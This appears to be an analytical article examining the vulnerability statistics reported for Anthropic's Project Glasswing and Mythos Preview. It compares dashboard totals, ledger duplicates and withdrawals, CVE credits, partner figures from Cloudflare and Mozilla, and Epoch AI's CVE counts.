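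Such bugs should not count towards the dashboard's patch total, which Anthropic defines as including only patches that landed after the report. Date errors could also explain some of the 18. Garrity noticed that the reveal dates did not match the days when findings appeared in the ledger, because Anthropic updated the ledger in bulk. On the c-blosc2 card, the step "Reported to tracker", which Anthropic later renamed "Discovered or logged", comes two days after the report went to the maintainer.

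### The November dashboard beside May's

The dashboard of 2 November shows much larger totals at every stage.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 14,947 |
| Reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 | 4,476 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) | 4,283 (95.7%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3,491 |
| Projects with at least one report | 281 | 680 | 399 |
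| Patched | 97 | 629 | 532 |

The percentages in the third row are shares of the findings reviewed. The increase implies that reviewers confirmed about 4,283 of the 4,476 findings they checked since May, or 96%. These figures are approximate because a firm may have changed its mind about an older finding.

The higher rate does not show that Mythos Preview had become more accurate, because the November totals include findings by other Claude models. They also go back to 1 November 2025, three months before the Mythos scan began. Anthropic describes filters for severity and date of discovery but none for the model, so readers can't separate Mythos Preview's results from the rest.

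The rate rose as the firms reviewed more findings, whereas it should have fallen if they had begun with the most convincing ones. But newer models kept adding findings for them to choose from, and they had reviewed only 17% of the candidates.

CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported on 6 October that Anthropic's own open-source scanning had found 5,500 vulnerabilities since April. That is close to the confirmed count, which would have been about 5,300 that day if it had grown steadily between May and November. Both figures come from Anthropic, so the match supports their consistency but not their accuracy.

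### CVEs credited to Anthropic

Garrity also keeps his own list of CVE records credited to Anthropic, which relies less on the company's reporting. In April, VulnCheck searched the whole CVE catalogue for the word "Anthropic" and found 75 records. Of these, 35 were for flaws in products such as Anthropic's own Claude Code, and 40 credited Anthropic or researchers working with it. Only one record was explicitly tied to Glasswing.

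The total rose to 126 in July and 442 in November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The November total is about 0.5% of the 93,450 CVEs published in 2026. Garrity now also searches GitHub advisories, Linux kernel changes and the ledger, and checks advisories by hand.

His list does not measure the results of the Mythos scan. In April, 28 of the 40 records were for Firefox, and all 28 had come out before Glasswing began. The list also leaves out bugs that maintainers fixed without a CVE and bugs whose credits do not mention Anthropic. VulnCheck noted in April that the organisations issuing CVEs fill in the credits differently. The 442 therefore shows that Anthropic's researchers and models had found many publicly recorded vulnerabilities, but dividing it by 37,966 would not give a success rate.

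VulnCheck had evidence that attackers had used two of the 442, CVE-2026-26980 and CVE-2026-61500. The first is a flaw in the publishing software Ghost that lets anyone read data from a site's database without logging in. VulnCheck had seen attackers use it against its decoy servers.

Garrity took the low number as evidence that the danger had been exaggerated. Two of 442 is 0.45%, while the exploited vulnerabilities VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of the year equaled 1.4% of the CVEs published. But evidence of attacks often appears some time after a vulnerability is published. The median time from publication to listing was 80 days for the vulnerabilities VulnCheck added in that period, and 316 of the 442 were new to Garrity's list since his July report. Attacks are also a poor measure of whether a bug was serious, because private reporting is meant to get it fixed before anyone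 exploits it.

### Whether maintainers had fixed 217 bugs or 629

VulnCheck's harshest claim in November was that maintainers had fixed only 217 of the 37,966 findings, including 15 since September. The dashboard lists 629 patches, 208 more than in September.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, an article on the German site KIberblick, compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's dashboard. He found that the individual numbers were correct but that VulnCheck had interpreted some of them in a way the dashboard does not support. VulnCheck used the 217 findings marked "fixed" in the ledger rather than all 629 for which Anthropic knows of a patch, which makes the share of fixed bugs look smaller.

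Cornelißen pointed out VulnCheck's commercial interest but agreed with it that too much of the work falls on maintainers. KIberblick has a commercial interest too, as it runs a smaller AI search for open-source vulnerabilities and contrasts its results with Anthropic's. It reports 120 findings in 15 projects, 80% of them fixed.

The ledger's totals support his reading of the 217 fixed entries. Poireault breaks down its 7,349 entries as 4,866 reported, 217 fixed, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. The reported and fixed entries add up to 5,083, only four fewer than the 5,087 reports on the dashboard. The roughly 400 patched findings not marked "fixed" are therefore probably among the 4,866 reported entries.

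Anthropic seems to mark a finding as fixed only when it reveals the details. The ledger hides a project's name until then, and in September Garrity could count the projects behind all 202 fixed findings. A recently patched bug would therefore appear in the 629 but not yet in the 217.

The usual 45-day wait after a patch can't explain the whole difference. Anthropic knew of 421 patches by 8 September, so nearly all of those findings should have been public by 2 November, 55 days later, but the ledger showed only 217 as fixed. Anthropic may have extended some of the waits or marked some patched findings as duplicates. Otherwise, it was about 200 findings behind its own publication schedule.

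The 629 is thus the better estimate of how many bugs maintainers had fixed, and Anthropic had opened 217 of the fixes to outside inspection. Both numbers should be compared with the 5,087 reports maintainers had received, rather than with all 37,966 candidates. Anthropic knew of patches for 12% of those reports, and the ledger showed 4% as fixed.

VulnCheck and Poireault also made the ledger sound more informative than it is. VulnCheck described all 7,349 entries as "made public", although most showed little more than a hash, dates, a status and severity ratings. Poireault wrote that 5,276 entries had been validated as real and unique, but 3,225 of the reports had gone to maintainers without a review. The ledger also omitted most of the 4,147 confirmed bugs still waiting to be reported, since it had only 193 entries for findings that maintainers had not received.

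### Duplicates, withdrawals and the rising rate

Between September and November, the number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600. VulnCheck gives 1,654 in its text and 1,670 in a table, but only 1,654 fits the total of 7,349 entries. The duplicates and the 419 withdrawals together left 28% of the entries inactive. Garrity asked how Anthropic's true positive rate could have risen to 94.2% at the same time.

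He saw the duplicates as proof of his September warning that other people would find and fix the bugs while Anthropic's findings waited. But Anthropic uses "duplicate" in two ways on its About page. In the ledger, it means a finding that was the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, while on a finding card it means an issue that was already known or that someone had reported separately. The 1,654 are duplicates in the ledger's sense, so they show that Anthropic had logged the same bugs more than once, not how often other researchers found them first.

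The 419 withdrawals are harder to interpret. Anthropic withdraws an entry if it retracts the finding, learns that the issue was already known, or edits the details, since an edited file needs a new hash and a new entry. Some of the 419 are therefore mistakes or bugs that others had found, while others may only be corrections to the text. Withdrawals fell from 9% of the ledger in September to 6% in November. Garrity compared them with the number of fixes, but that comparison is a weak measure of accuracy because fixes depend on how much time maintainers have.

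Anthropic acknowledged the duplicates in a note on the same page. It had lowered three totals since its 2 October update: all reports to maintainers, reports that maintainers had acknowledged, and reports sent to them directly. Anthropic did not mention a fall in reports sent after review there. This suggests that most of the duplicates were direct disclosures, which no firm had checked.

Unreviewed reports fell from nearly 5,000 to 3,225 during October, which supports the same conclusion. The drop is close to the combined rise in duplicates and withdrawals since September, just over 1,800. The periods do not match exactly, and Anthropic may have sent new reports in the meantime, so the close agreement is partly luck.

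If most of the duplicates had never been reviewed, they were not among the 6,376 findings used to calculate the 94.2% true positive rate. Removing them would lower the number of reports without changing that rate. This is the most likely answer to Garrity's question, and it means the two trends do not contradict each other.

The 94.2% is not a measure of distinct, new bugs, because Anthropic counts known bugs as true positives and has not said whether it removes confirmed findings that it later withdraws or identifies as duplicates. In the extreme case, if firms had reviewed and confirmed all 1,654 duplicates, only 68% of the reviewed findings would be real and distinct. The October scanner test described by Help Net Security, in which 11 in every 96 real findings were duplicates, suggests a smaller correction. At that rate, the share would be about 83%.

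The Ghost flaw shows how hard Anthropic's public records are to follow from outside. In June, Garrity gave its finding identifier as ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR, but the November dashboard lists the same CVE under ANT-2026-69D8H6RP. Anthropic may have logged the bug twice or replaced one entry with another.

Outsiders also can't tell from the current ledger how many of the duplicates and withdrawals a firm had reviewed. Once Anthropic marks an unrevealed finding as duplicate or withdrawn, the entry shows only its hash, date and new status, without the firm's severity rating. But Anthropic never removes the hashes, so anyone who saved the full ledger before the November update could match its hashes to those in the new version and see which duplicate or withdrawn entries once had a firm's rating.

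## Where the figure of 10,000 comes from

Most of the May headlines gave a figure of more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Outsiders can't check that figure with Anthropic's ledger and dashboard, because they cover only open-source software. Anthropic gave the figure twice in its update of 22 May, and the two passages differ on who found the bugs.

### Two wordings in one post

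Anthropic began the update by saying that "we and our approximately 50 partners" had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. It later wrote that most partners had each found hundreds in their own software and that "collectively, they've found more than ten thousand." It then described the nearly 3,900 serious bugs projected from its open-source scan as "in addition to" those found for the partners.

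In the later passages, the 10,000 is the total number of serious flaws found by the partners. Anthropic also described it this way on 2 June, writing in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that "these partners have so far found more than 10,000" such flaws.

The opening leaves it unclear whether the number includes Anthropic's own findings, as "we" suggests. The opening and the later passage can both be true, because "more than ten thousand" is a minimum, and if the partners passed it alone, they also passed it together with Anthropic. But if the 10,000 included the 6,202 open-source findings that the model rated high or critical, the partners might have found only about 3,800, which would contradict the later passage. In April, Anthropic's researchers had also reported serious findings of their own in closed-source software, and the update does not mention where those are counted.

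The total is at least consistent with the claim about individual partners, since 10,000 divided among 50 partners is 200 each. But the period it covers is unclear. Anthropic counted the open-source findings as of 22 May, but it described the partners' results only as those "after one month", although it was writing more than six weeks after the launch. According to Anthropic, many partners had also used the model for several weeks before the launch.

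### How the press read it

The Hacker News followed the figure of 10,000 with "Of these vulnerabilities, 6,202", which implied that about six in ten of the serious bugs were in open-source projects and the rest were in the partners' own products.

Business Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000+ vulnerabilities, flags security bottleneck* correctly gave 10,000 as the partners' combined total. But it then said that a "significant portion of this discovery effort" had gone into open-source software and cited Anthropic's scan as evidence, which again conflates the partners' total with the scan.

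Another mistake is to apply the open-source confirmation rate to the partners' findings. The summary at the top of TechRadar's *After one month, most partners have each found hundreds of critical- or high-severity vulnerabilities* gives the 10,000 figure, then reports that independent validation had confirmed 90% of the assessed findings. But the security firms had assessed only findings from Anthropic's open-source scan.

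Other outlets distinguished the open-source scan from the partner programme. Techzine described the scan as "parallel to" the programme, and The Decoder wrote that it took place "alongside partner work". Both still credited the 10,000 jointly to Anthropic and its partners, as Anthropic had in its opening. TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* credited only the invited companies and left out the open-source scan.

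By November, some coverage had made the opposite mistake. Poireault treated the open-source dashboard as a record of all of Project Glasswing. But Cornelißen pointed out that when partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find bugs in their own software and fix them quietly, those bugs never appear in Anthropic's public records. The number of fixes across the whole project is unknown and could be much larger than the dashboard's count.

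### Why the totals cannot be added

Anthropic called the open-source findings additional, which may suggest adding them to the 10,000. The total would be about 16,200 using the model's own count of 6,202, about 13,900 using the projected 3,900, or about 11,100 using the 1,094 that reviewers had confirmed.

None of these sums has a clear meaning, because Anthropic did not say how far the partners had checked their findings. Some partners may have reported only bugs that their engineers had confirmed, while others may have passed on the model's ratings. If all 10,000 were unchecked and were as accurate as the open-source findings, nearly four in ten would turn out to be false or less serious than claimed, whereas none would if the partners had already confirmed them all.

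Both totals could also include the same bug. The launch partners include the Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, and Google and Microsoft, which maintain some of their own. Anthropic also gave more than 40 other organisations access so that they could scan "both first-party and open-source systems". One partner, the internet services company Cloudflare, wrote in *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) that it had scanned the open-source projects it depends on as well as its own code. Anthropic has not named the projects in its own scan, so outsiders cannot compare them with the projects its partners scanned.

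Two partners could also find the same flaw in a library they both use and each count it. Anthropic has not said whether it looked for such duplicates. Partners may have had trouble spotting them because, according to Techzine, Anthropic had only recently allowed them to share findings more broadly, including with open-source maintainers.

### The evidence behind each total

Anthropic published far more about the open-source findings than about the partners' findings.

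| | Partners' findings | Anthropic's open-source scan |
|---|---|---|
| High or critical findings | More than 10,000 | 6,202 |
| Source of the severity rating | Not stated | The model |
| Number reviewed | Not published | 1,752 |
| True positive rate | Not published | 90.6% |
| Confirmed as high or critical | Not published | 1,094 |
| Public record of individual findings | None from Anthropic | Hashes of reported findings |

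The partners' findings may be just as accurate. A company that scans its own software knows how customers run it and which parts an attacker can reach, while the security firms often had to guess at both. The company also has to fix the bugs, so it has a reason to reject false ones. But the partners are not disinterested. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project and its other participants, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer the model through their cloud services.

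Anthropic said it could not yet fully describe the partners' findings without putting users at risk. That doesn't explain why it left out how many findings the partners had reviewed or rejected, since those totals would not help an attacker.

### What Cloudflare counted

Cloudflare is the only company for which Anthropic gave both a total and a breakdown by severity. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them (20%) high or critical severity. If the partner total of 10,000 counts bugs the same way, those 400 make up at most 4% of it.

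Anthropic added that Cloudflare's team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers, but gave no rate for either. Cloudflare's post, published four days earlier, contains no bug count or false positive rate, but it describes the search, which covered more than 50 of the company's code repositories. About 50 agents at a time looked for specific types of flaw, and a separate agent then tried to disprove each finding. Later steps merged findings with the same cause and, for flaws in shared libraries, checked whether an attacker could reach them from outside.

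Cloudflare set up its search to report too much so that it would miss less, and relied on later steps to remove the noise. Its false positive rate would therefore be much higher if measured on the raw findings than after those steps. The 2,000 could also have been counted at either point. Cloudflare says it triaged and validated every vulnerability the work surfaced, which suggests that its engineers had checked the findings or were going to.

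Severity also complicates the count because Mythos Preview is good at combining several minor bugs into one serious attack. Cloudflare considered this one of the model's main advances. A company could record a chain of three minor bugs as three low-severity bugs or as one high-severity vulnerability, and Anthropic did not mention a common rule for partners to follow.

### What Mozilla counted

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, counted the 271 vulnerabilities it had fixed in Firefox 150, released on 21 April. Cloudflare's figure of 2,000 covers bugs found, whether or not they had been fixed.

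It is unclear whether the 271 belong to the partner total. Anthropic listed them among the experiences of "external testers", after discussing the partners, but VulnCheck describes Mozilla as a participant in Project Glasswing. Including them would barely change the 10,000, since fewer than 271 were serious.

The 271 Firefox vulnerabilities are hard to find in the public records. Mozilla's advisory for the release (2026) lists 43 CVE records, only three of which credit researchers using Claude. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* took this as a sign that many of the 271 were probably minor or did not qualify for a public CVE.

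That inference was wrong. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the three credited records are not part of the 271 at all, because they cover bugs that Anthropic's researchers had sent in a couple of months earlier. Mozilla groups the bugs that its own staff find into a few shared records. The Firefox 150 advisory has three of these:

| CVE record | Bugs it covers |
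|---|---|
| CVE-2026-6784 | 154 |
| CVE-2026-6785 | 55 |
| CVE-2026-6786 | 107 |
| Total | 316 |

The total exceeds 271 because Mozilla's staff also found bugs with other AI models, by manual inspection, and by fuzzing (feeding a program large amounts of unusual input to make it fail). The records list Mozilla's engineers and its fuzzing team as the reporters, not Claude, so searching the CVE catalogue for credits to Anthropic will turn up the three older bugs but not the 271.

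Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs (66%) high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Its share of serious bugs is more than three times Cloudflare's, but this doesn't show that Firefox was in worse condition. Mozilla rates a bug high if ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it and the crash is of a type that might be exploitable. It generally doesn't build an exploit to confirm this. Some of the bugs are useful only to an attacker who has already taken over another part of the browser. A company that gave lower ratings to bugs that are hard to exploit would report fewer serious ones from the same code.

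This is a cautious standard for deciding what to fix, and Mozilla explains it openly. But a total that combines Mozilla's ratings with those of Cloudflare and dozens of other companies has no single definition of "high or critical".

### Whether public records support the total

Serious vulnerabilities in partners' products should eventually show up as CVE records, at least when customers have to install a fix. The research group Epoch AI has tracked high and critical CVEs from 21 large software makers and open-source organisations. Its first count, *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026), reported about 1,500 in June, more than three times the highest monthly number before the April announcement. In an update, Epoch AI (2026) put June at about 1,550 and July at about 2,500, compared with an earlier monthly record of about 490.

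The increase fits Anthropic's claim that large companies were suddenly finding many more serious bugs, but it is too small to confirm the figure of 10,000. June and July together had about 3,070 more CVEs than two months at the old record would have had. Even if Glasswing partners had found all of these extra CVEs with Mythos Preview, that would account for less than a third of the 10,000.

The shortfall does not disprove the claim either, because Epoch AI counts vulnerabilities when an organisation publishes them, which can be months after discovery, and cannot count those that stay private. A company that fixes a flaw in its own online service may never publish a CVE. Mozilla is one of the 21 organisations, and its 316 grouped bugs add at most three to the count.

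The data also cannot show who or what found a bug. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes its 21 organisations as companies that used Mythos Preview through Glasswing, but Epoch AI chose them because they are prominent and publish CVEs regularly. Only seven match companies that Anthropic named as launch partners, although others may be among the more than 40 it did not name. OpenAI began a similar programme with its own models on 7 May. Epoch AI also notes that companies may have spent much more on searching, and that older models might have found many of the same bugs.

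Similarly, VulnCheck found a 563% increase in CVE disclosures for the Chrome browser, and Google has confirmed that it takes part in Glasswing, but neither fact shows how many of the disclosed bugs Mythos Preview found.

Severity ratings in the CVE catalogue are no more uniform than the partners' ratings. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) uses the score from the organisation that issued the record, or a score from another source if the issuer gave none, according to its notes. Organisations also differ in what they issue records for. Since 2024, the Linux project has issued CVEs for thousands of bug fixes that it copied into older versions of its software.

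The increase has continued well after the period the May total covers. Across all organisations that issue CVEs, Epoch AI counted 8,491 high or critical records in October 2026, up from 2,227 in December 2025, the highest month of that year. By October, many more companies had access to capable models, so newer records are even harder to connect to the first 50 partners.

### No breakdown since May

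Anthropic does not appear to have published a breakdown of the 10,000 by partner, severity or stage of review. When it launched Glasswing, it promised to report within 90 days, by 6 July, on what it had learned and on the fixed vulnerabilities it could disclose. The May update met part of that promise, and in it Anthropic said it would provide "much more detail" once users had widely installed the patches.

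Anthropic's June announcement repeated the total of 10,000 without adding to it. Its October figures and the November dashboard cover only Anthropic's own open-source scanning. The project added more partners from June, so even a new partner total would not show how many of the original 10,000 findings were real, serious or fixed.
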